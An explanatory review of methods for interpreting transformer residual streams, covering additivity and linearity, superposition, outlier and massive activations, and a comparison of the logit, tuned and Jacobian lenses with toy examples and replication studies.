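# Interpreting the Residual Stream of Transformers: Methods and Their Validity

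## The residual stream and the assumptions made about it

A large language model predicts how a piece of text continues. Almost all current models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each position in the text has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Layers can pass information to later layers only through this vector, which is why most interpretability research, the attempt to work out what a model is computing, starts there.

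The few thousand numbers in a residual stream vector have no labels, so any method that translates them into a statement like "the model has already computed the answer 'Paris'" must assume something about how the stream stores information. Some of the common assumptions are much better supported than others.

### From tokens to logits

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's openly released Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector of d numbers, where d runs from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then updates the vector twice, once through an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and once through an MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which works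 on each position by itself.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the equations for the Llama design, which has strongly influenced later open models. With h₁ for the embedding at one position and Fᵢ for the i-th sublayer, each step is

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ)), where norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

RMSNorm normalises a vector by rescaling it to the fixed length √d. It acts only on the copy that the sublayer receives, so the stream itself stays unnormalised. This arrangement is called pre-norm.

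An attention sublayer consists of several heads. A head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. At position t it then adds to the stream

W_O · Σₛ A(t,s) v(s), where A(t,s) = softmax over s ≤ t of q(t)·k(s) / √d_head

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. Queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on; values and the output matrix W_O determine what it brings over. The MLP computes

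MLP(x) = W_down · [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

Here x is the normalised vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function whose output is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The entries of the bracketed vector are the MLP's neurons. The output is the sum of the columns of W_down, each multiplied by the value of its corresponding neuron.

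After the last of n sublayers the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · norm(hₙ₊₁)

The matrix W_U, the unembedding, has one row per token, so a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised final vector. A last softmax converts logits into probabilities. Substituting each update into the next gives

hₙ₊₁ = h₁ + F₁(norm(h₁)) + F₂(norm(h₂)) + … + Fₙ(norm(hₙ))

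The final vector is the embedding plus the output of every sublayer, each with weight one.

### A toy stream

A one-layer example with a two-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation shows how this sum is useful. The embedding is (1, 0), the attention output is (0, 2) and the MLP output is (1, −1). The vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" with unembedding vector (1, 1) and "Rome" with (1, −1). Because the logits are dot products with these unembedding vectors, each part of the sum contributes separately to each logit.

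| Part of the stream | Vector | Share in "Paris" | Share in "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Attention output | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| MLP output | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The model gives "Paris" a probability of about 88%. The two cities' logits are equal after the embedding, attention puts "Paris" four points ahead, and the MLP reduces that lead to two. The gap between the logits is always twice the second coordinate, so in this stream the direction (0, 1) represents "Paris rather than Rome".

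Restoring normalisation multiplies the final vector, and therefore both logits, by about 0.63. Their order stays the same, but the factor depends on the whole sum, so each sublayer's contribution to the logits now depends on what the others added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the interpretation of this structure that most later work has adopted. It treats the stream as a communication channel, or shared memory, that does no processing of its own. A sublayer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix and "writes" by adding its output, which stays in the stream until a later sublayer cancels it. A head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write without disturbing each other. The paper also reports hints of memory management, in the form of neurons whose output vectors point nearly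 opposite to the directions they read.

There is some direct evidence that the residual stream works as a shared memory. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces how early layers write into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read, and identifies a three-dimensional one in the small model GPT-2. But Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with models of at most two layers and no MLPs, and they set normalisation aside. The shared memory is a useful idealisation, but it explains little about what later layers do with what they read.

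### Additivity and linearity

People who call the residual stream "linear" may mean different things. Some mean that the updates are additive, which is true by construction. Others mean the linear representation hypothesis, a claim that training produces features (properties of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in French") that correspond to directions in the stream. Still others mean that a change to the stream has predictable effects downstream, so that a vector added at one layer arrives more or less intact at the end. Steering, which adds a vector to alter behaviour, is easiest to justify if this is true. Using a lens, which turns a mid-network activation into scores over the vocabulary, relies on a related assumption that activations in the middle of the network already have the same format as those at the end.

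In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt objects to inferring predictable effects from additive updates. Adding a vector v after some layer would change the final vector by v if the outputs of later sublayers stayed the same. But those outputs change, because each sublayer now receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly.

The toy stream shows the failure. Suppose its MLP has a single neuron that takes the second coordinate, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with 0, and writes (1, −1) multiplied by the result. After attention the stream is (1, 2), so the neuron's value is 1 and the MLP writes (1, −1), as in the table. If we add v = (0, −2) just before the MLP, the neuron receives a second coordinate of 0, so its value is 0 and the MLP writes nothing. The final vector is (1, 0), and the two cities tie. Additivity seems to predict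 a final vector of (2, 1) + (0, −2) = (2, −1) instead, with "Rome" ahead by 3 to 1.

One part of Hewitt's argument depends on the model. He writes the MLP with a normalisation after its output matrix and concludes that even what the MLP writes to the stream is not linear in its neurons' values. The Llama equations have no such step, so there the MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which Hewitt allows would be "mildly interesting". The rest of his argument does not depend on the extra normalisation. The neurons' values and the input normalisation are still non-linear in the stream, and attention still mixes in other positions. The prediction also fails in the toy example, which has no normalisation.

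The effect of an added vector also depends on the layer, which makes it even harder to predict. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports Heimersheim and Turner's observation that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially over the layers in several models. Since each sublayer receives a copy rescaled to a fixed length, an added vector of a given size tends to have less effect the later it is added.

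Hewitt also points out that a network with no residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last and zero on the others, so additivity in his sense is easy to satisfy. This goes a little too far, because in a residual network every sublayer has its own term in the final sum. Without these terms, the table above could not split the logits of one run among the components. But this split only describes a run that has already happened and doesn't predict what the model would do after a change.

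Golden (2025) shows the same limit in a different way in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. He freezes the non-linear factors (the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's activation function) at their values for one input. This leaves a linear map from the input embeddings to the output, which reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. But the map holds only at that input, not even for inputs very close to it, so every new sequence needs a new map.

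In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the strongest recent argument that the architecture favours linear methods. Attention heads compute values from the stream by multiplying by a matrix, and the unembedding computes logits the same way. The paper proves that any feature the model recovers through such a matrix must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The proof is that if the readout w·h has the same value in two contexts, the difference between the two activations must be orthogonal to w.

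The "Invariant Subspace Necessity" theorem proves less than its name suggests because it assumes linearity. It applies only to "communicable" features, and by definition a feature is communicable only if a linear readout recovers it. The theorem does not establish how many of a model's features meet that condition, and the paper exempts features that act through queries and keys.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual unembedding. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear classifier succeeded too. So when a non-linear component reads the activations, the network can use representations that linear methods miss. The MLPs in every layer of an ordinary transformer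 are such components.

Saurez and his co-authors also predict that a token supplies the direction for its own concept. In the best attention head of Llama 3 8B, directions taken only from the class names sorted indirect descriptions into six animal classes with 84% accuracy. In GPT-2 Small, accuracy was 25%, compared with 17% for guessing. Both models satisfy the architectural assumptions, so the difference must come from what they learned.

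The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look. The theorem gives a reason to expect linear structure wherever the model reads a vector with a matrix, especially at the last layer, where Hewitt also accepts that the predictions are log-linear. It doesn't guarantee that structure in a vector that still has twenty layers to pass through. Hewitt suggests that additive edits often work because residual connections make it easy for training to find functions that use the additive flow. He wants each method judged on its results, which seems right given the evidence here.

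### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines the linear representation hypothesis precisely. A representation is linear if each feature f has a direction W_f and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features can be very complicated functions of the text, as long as the activation is a linear function of the features. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

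A space of d dimensions can hold more than d features if their directions need not be perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can be represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5, although neither of those features is present. These false readings are called interference. Here they are negative, so a neuron that replaces negative values with zero removes them, and two dimensions can hold three features without interference when only one is active at a time.

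Features interfere when they are active together. If two of the three are active, each of those two reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0, the same as in an empty stream. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were always active, the networks kept as many as there were dimensions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored extra ones by arranging their directions in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. A triangle fits three features into two dimensions, so by the researchers' measure each feature has two thirds of a dimension.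 They warned that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

One would expect superposition in the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them write to the same vector, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons so far outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split activations into a few learned directions, exist largely because of superposition. The problem also affects the weights that connect features across layers. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) have come to regard this as a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining the model in general.

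### Outlier dimensions and the question of axes

If features are arbitrary directions, the individual coordinates of the stream should have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is so because you can rotate the stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers usually describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

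Trained models do not fully fit the assumption that no coordinate of the residual stream is special. *BERT Busters* (2021) describes a handful of "outlier dimensions" in BERT, an early language model from Google, and in related models. Disabling them badly damaged performance, even though it changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. Later work found "massive activations", in which single coordinates reach a thousand to ten thousand times the typical size at only a few tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports them at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2.

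Sun and colleagues traced these spikes through several models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 sublayers, the fourth writes the extreme values, the stream carries them along, and the sixty-second removes them by adding their negatives. Whether a token produces a spike depends mostly on its position. In the seven models they checked, over 98% of vocabulary items produce one when they come first in the text. Normalisation then shrinks all the other values at that token, so the sublayers receive nearly the same vector whatever the token is. Attention weight that a head does not need elsewhere goes to these tokens by default.

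Two such tokens can have a cosine similarity close to 1 even when their remaining thousands of coordinates differ substantially.

The origin of the special axes is partly settled. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers provisionally attributed them to the optimiser Adam, according to the summary on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Adam scales the training update of each parameter separately, which ties training to the coordinate axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation with a variant of Adam that does the scaling in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminated the outliers. The placement of normalisation also matters. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a second normalisation to each sublayer's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, with slightly better prediction. Replacing the normalisation with a bounded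 function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153, and attention with a gate controlled by the current activation nearly eliminated the spikes. Not every change to the architecture works, however. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the spikes reappeared inside it.

A model can do without massive activations if it trains without them, but a model trained with them may depend on them. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamping the three largest coordinates raised the prediction error in all three models tested, though on only eight sequences. The exact trigger for massive activations is still disputed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a single input coordinate of one MLP, and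 finds that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether coordinates other than the outliers carry meaning, using 12 models and excluding tokens with extreme norms. For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-matching coordinate of a second model on some sentences and measured the correlation on different ones. They then randomly rotated the second model's stream and repeated the procedure. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. This drop was tiny, but it appeared in every pair of models, and similar drops appeared when the targets were brain recordings or linguistic properties such as grammaticality. The effect was near zero in untrained networks and grew during training.

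The best rotation found did far better than the original axes on every target. Reading single coordinates is therefore slightly better than reading random directions, but much worse than reading well-chosen ones.

### Encoded, used and computed

Methods for studying the residual stream address three different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless as an answer to another.

In the toy stream after attention, the second coordinate encodes which city is ahead. Lenses, probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and sparse autoencoders are all used to find this kind of information. But suppose a head also wrote the language of the text to a third coordinate, and every later matrix gave that coordinate zero weight. A probe would identify the language with perfect accuracy, even though erasing it would not change the model's behavior.

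To find out which parts of the residual stream a model uses, a researcher has to change them and watch the output. Subtracting 2 from the second coordinate turned a win for "Paris" into a tie, so the toy model uses that coordinate. The same test on the third coordinate would not change the output.

Explaining how the result is computed requires naming the steps. In this example, a neuron subtracts 1 from the second coordinate, sets negative results to zero and writes a multiple of (1, −1), which raises the score for "Rome" and leaves the score for "Paris" unchanged. These steps describe the example's entire MLP, but a real MLP has thousands of neurons that read overlapping features. Circuit analysis aims to find the few neurons that matter for a given task.

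## Reading the stream as words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Residual-stream vectors from earlier layers have the same number of dimensions as the final one, so a researcher can also multiply them by the unembedding matrix W_U and see which tokens score highest. The three best-known lenses all do this, and differ only in what they do to the activation first. That step matters because, for the same activation, one lens can list the model's answer while another lists an intermediate step towards it.

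### The logit lens

The simplest lens unembeds the activation as it is. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after trying it on GPT-2. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ,

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining sublayers added nothing. It needs no training, and each reading takes one multiplication by W_U.

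On the toy stream from the previous section, again without normalisation, it gives these readings:

| Stream after | Vector | "Paris" | "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Attention | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 98% |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 88% |

The readings are sensible because each coordinate means the same thing at every stage. Suppose instead that a model's last sublayer swaps the two coordinates by adding (y − x, x − y) to its input (x, y). If the stream just before this sublayer is (−1, 1), the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0 and "Rome" a score of −2, so it reads "Paris". But the final vector is (1, −1), which gives "Paris" 0 and "Rome" 2, so the model outputs "Rome".

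Real models also change their format between layers, some much more than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists Meta's OPT models as another case where the logit lens fails completely, and mentions that its readings are biased towards some tokens.

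### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues responded by training a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here A_ℓ is a d × d matrix and b_ℓ is a fixed vector called the bias. Training adjusts both to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. This divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The *Tuned Lens* software documentation explains that a correction is necessary because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. In the swap example, a matrix that swaps the coordinates and a bias of zero would fit perfectly, and the lens would output "Rome".

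The cost is moderate. Google's Gemma 3 4B has a stream of 2,560 dimensions, so each layer's correction has about 6.6 million parameters.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution. Belrose and colleagues report that it comes closer to that distribution than the logit lens does and predicts text considerably better. It also gives plausible readings in the layers of GPT-Neo where the logit lens fails.

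The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer rather than to show the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens "skips ahead" to the output in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model must work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red", the lens's top token is "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appears in some layers but ranks lower. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, the lens gives the next letter of the sequence and misses the intermediate concepts.

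Information missing from a lens's top words may still be in the scores. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. They then trained small classifiers on the tuned-lens scores of just the top two answer tokens at every layer. These scores retained much of the stream's information about the image, including attributes that the question had not mentioned.

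### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained correction with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues measure how the final vector at a position t′ responds to small changes in the layer-ℓ vector at position t, where t′ is either the same position or a later one. They then average over positions and prompts:

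J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the swap example, J_ℓ swaps the coordinates, so it turns (−1, 1) into (1, −1) and the lens outputs "Rome".

The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, called the token's J-lens vector. This is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, most raises the token's logit at the current position or later ones. For "Rome" in the swap example, it is (−1, 1). A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap. "J-space" is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

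The averaging is necessary because slopes depend on the text. In the original toy stream, the MLP's neuron switches on when the second coordinate exceeds 1. The Jacobian of the MLP step turns (x, y) into (x + y, 0) when the neuron is on and leaves (x, y) unchanged when it is off. If the neuron is on in a quarter of texts, the average Jacobian turns (x, y) into (x + y/4, 3y/4). Applied to the stream after attention, (1, 2), this gives (1.5, 1.5), with a score of 3 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome". The true final score for "Rome" is 1, and the logit lens gave −1 at that point, so the J-lens is closer but still wrong. The average map also doesn't describe the model's behaviour on any single text.

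Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts. They argue that the Jacobian on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever that particular text does with the concept. Averaging is meant to keep only the disposition.

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) per sequence for each dimension of the stream. The researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. A stream of 2,560 dimensions would therefore need 2.56 million backward passes, though in practice they run in batches. On Sonnet 4.5, ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and using more gave only modest gains.

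Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also found that the method takes little compute. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write, he reports using four prompts to fit a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

### Why a Jacobian and a regression disagree

The tuned lens and the J-lens both put a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but they give very different words. Nanda explains the difference by treating the tuned lens as a regression, which finds the best guess for the final vector given the activation. If the activation contains "basketball", for example, that guess includes everything that tends to accompany basketball, including results that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures how the output would change if the activation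 contained slightly more "basketball". Such a tiny change leaves the non-linear units in their existing state, so it does not trigger new processing.

A regression slope can differ greatly from the Jacobian. Suppose that one coordinate of the stream is 1 in texts about France and 0 in all others, and that in exactly those texts a later attention head copies "Paris" from an earlier position, adding 2 to its logit. A regression of the logit on the coordinate gives a slope of 2. But the head doesn't use the coordinate, so changing it has no effect on the logit, and the Jacobian is 0. The regression attributes the head's later contribution to the coordinate.

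Nanda's point about non-linear units can't be the whole explanation. By Stein's lemma, if activations were Gaussian and the output depended only on them, a function's average slope would equal its regression slope, however non-linear the function was. Gurnee and colleagues use the lemma to motivate a related method, but acknowledge that neither condition holds in a transformer. Activations are not Gaussian, and the output also depends on other positions, as in the France example. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that activations are not Gaussian. It rejects an earlier account of the J-lens as an approximate regression because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

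The tuned lens matches the prediction at the current position, while the J-lens also includes effects on later positions. In Nanda's example prompt, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. A lens that includes later positions is more likely to find it.

### Comparing the three lenses

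For their main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts on which Sonnet 4.5 must compute a known one-word intermediate result that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, association, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme planning in poetry, and typos. They chose one token position per prompt and counted a success if the intermediate result was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the results for many values of k into one score per lens, which is 1 if the intermediate result always ranks first.

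The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and association, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on association and poetry. Removing or swapping J-lens directions also changed the model's output more than doing the same with the other lenses' directions.

The test favors a lens that shows intermediate steps, because the researchers excluded every case where the intermediate was also the output. In the association and poetry tasks, the token after the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, which is what a good next-token predictor should list. The ranking changed when the researchers scored the lenses on agreement with the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens agreed most at every depth, and the J-lens agreed less than even the logit lens through most of the network.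 The researchers regard the J-lens's low agreement as a strength. That seems fair if the aim is to see intermediate steps, but it also means that no single score can rank the lenses for every purpose.

The J-lens improves on the logit lens mainly in the middle of the network. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readings. Between layers 38 and 58, the J-lens begins to find intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. On the "Mars" prompt, it shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58. From about layer 62, the logit lens finds useful intermediate concepts too, and in the last few layers all three lenses converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens is "quite useful in practice" and captures much of the same content as the J-lens.

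They also tried several variants of the recipe:

- measuring effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which their default lens for Sonnet 4.5 does because the last layer can add noise
- holding attention patterns fixed while computing the slopes
- counting only effects on the current position, or only effects on later ones
- taking the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean

They found the results fairly consistent. The mean with the second-to-last layer was slightly better at finding intermediates, and fixed attention patterns could increase the effect of removing a direction. Nanda sees a larger difference in the same results: he thinks the variants restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly, so later positions account for most of the J-lens's lead. He adds that the scores may understate the benefit in earlier layers, because an intermediate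 usually persists into late layers, where the logit lens can find it too.

Nanda's group repeated the comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, with new prompts and a lens fitted on 25 sequences. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Nanda also counts association as a success despite poor scores, because the prompts allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked high. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. The J-lens's advantage therefore extends beyond Anthropic's models, but it is less uniform than the original results suggest.

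*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) independently compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. When the answer to a question was visible in the stream, the J-lens found it one or two layers earlier than the logit lens. The gain was small, but the two lenses' directions for a given word were very different. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, and reached 0.79 only at layer 33.

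The logit-lens and J-lens directions also have different effects when added to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the logit and tuned lenses as primarily decoding tools with little use for intervention. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear exception. Adding a word's logit-lens direction to the last token's vector made that word the top prediction at least 90% of the time from layers 6–8 onwards. The J-lens direction did not reach this rate until layers 22–30. They interpret the logit-lens direction as the word in its output form, which residual connections carry to the end almost unchanged, and the J-lens direction as what the later layers usually turn into the word.

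### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner tested the J-lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million), and it did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did better at 0 of 11 layers in the small model and 1 of 23 in the medium one, where the difference was a single rank. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, its median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43.

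The implementation was probably sound. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J_ℓ, and its gradients matched direct measurements of small changes. Increasing the number of sequences used for the fit from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten on Sonnet 4.5, though a much smaller model may need more.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured next-token prediction. The J-lens also came last on this measure in Anthropic's own comparison, so the result does not contradict the original paper. The experiment also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. None of the prompts had a known intermediate concept to look for, so the experiment did not test the J-lens's main purpose.

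A second measure, which is harder to dismiss, scored predictions of tokens one to five positions further ahead, where a lens that averages over later positions might be expected to do well. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural-log probability) at every distance, so it gave the correct token a probability thousands of times smaller. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance from about 5 nats to about 7. Still, the J-lens averages over every later position, and nobody claims that it predicts which word comes exactly three tokens later. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether smaller models have the structure they describe. For models of this size, there is no good evidence that the J-lens improves on the logit lens.

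Leaving the first 16 tokens of each sequence out of the fit lowered the J-lens's average median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 lowered it to 408. The massive activations described in the previous section tend to occur at the first token and may have distorted the fit. On Sonnet 4.5, however, excluding the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement. Nanda's group skipped the first four tokens on Qwen because those tokens had unusually long vectors. Anyone fitting a J-lens to a new model should probably check whether excluding early tokens helps.

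Much of the logit lens's apparent early success in the GPT-2 experiment came from favouring common tokens. Both the logit lens and the J-lens end with GPT-2's final normalisation and unembedding, which add an amount to each token's score that depends on the token but not on the input. Across the vocabulary, this amount correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still beat the J-lens at every layer after the correction.

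A lens can get better ranks than another while giving no information about the text. After the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ to zero, the J-lens got better ranks than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's three massive-activation coordinates.

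The tuned lens has a related weakness. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's matrix was close to the identity, and that without the bias vector its readings were nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions at those depths therefore came from the bias vector, which is the same for every input. Anyone who evaluates a lens by how well it predicts tokens should compare it with a baseline that always guesses the same common words, and look at which tokens the lens lists.

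### What an average Jacobian picks out

A J-lens reading depends on which directions the averaging preserves. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, as in the toy MLP, and show such a mismatch in four open language models. They then work out which directions the average favours.

Let K be the Jacobian in one context, from one position to a position τ tokens later. Their version of the lens averages K over later positions only, up to some maximum distance, and then over contexts. For a direction v of length 1, they define three quantities:

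- Magnitude, a(v), is the average length of Kv. It is large if a small change along v has a large effect on later outputs.
- Lag coherence, ρ_τ(v), is the average over contexts of the length of Kv after averaging over distances, divided by a(v). It is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token.
- Context coherence, ρ_c(v), is the length of Kv after averaging over both distances and contexts, divided by the average length after averaging over distances alone. It is 1 if the effect is the same in every context.

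Multiplying the three makes the denominators cancel, which leaves

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Suppose a small change along v always produces an effect of length 1. If the effect reverses at each token, it cancels over an even number of tokens, so the lag coherence is 0 and the lens gives the direction no weight. If the effect is constant within each text but points one way in three quarters of texts and the opposite way in the rest, the context coherence is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the lens gives the direction half weight.

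The equation holds by definition, so Ostrow and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict what the lens finds in a trained network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the strongest J-lens directions matched them in order of persistence in every training run. When they differed in how fast they moved around the ring, the predicted order held in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Varying context coherence also gave the predicted order, but with more noise, and some of the strongest directions matched other properties of the input.

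The theory helps explain several of Anthropic's observations. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space component accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variance, large or small, so the low figure doesn't show that the lens has missed the important directions. The lens should easily find a topic that the model keeps active over a whole passage, because the topic's effect is similar at every token, but it should have much more trouble finding grammatical information that changes with each word.

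The researchers propose a family of lenses that weight the distances differently to pick up such fast-changing information. They tested these lenses only on their toy task, and they acknowledge that all their experiments with trained models used toy models.

A concept absent from a J-lens reading may still be in the activation. Zahedi and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this in a real language model, Gemma, by checking how highly the J-lens ranks a word at that word's own position. Country names ranked first or second from layer 1 onwards. Words from antonym and translation exercises ranked only about 200th at layer 4, and those with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, tended to rank worse (the correlation was 0.45 for the antonym words and 0.71 for the translation words). "Flat", for example, has 24 senses and "decorative" has one. They attribute this pattern to averaging,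 since a word with many senses has no consistent effect until context selects one. In Ostrow's terms, these words have low context coherence.

### One token at a time

All three lenses can only list tokens from the model's vocabulary, so the reader has to infer longer words and phrases from individual tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows "blackmail" as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and the idea of a prompt injection as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection".

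The tokenizer therefore partly determines what a lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Nanda's group found a single token meaning "what does it mean" among the J-lens readings on crossword clues, wordplay and lines of verse that looked like prose. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar but have no single token for it.

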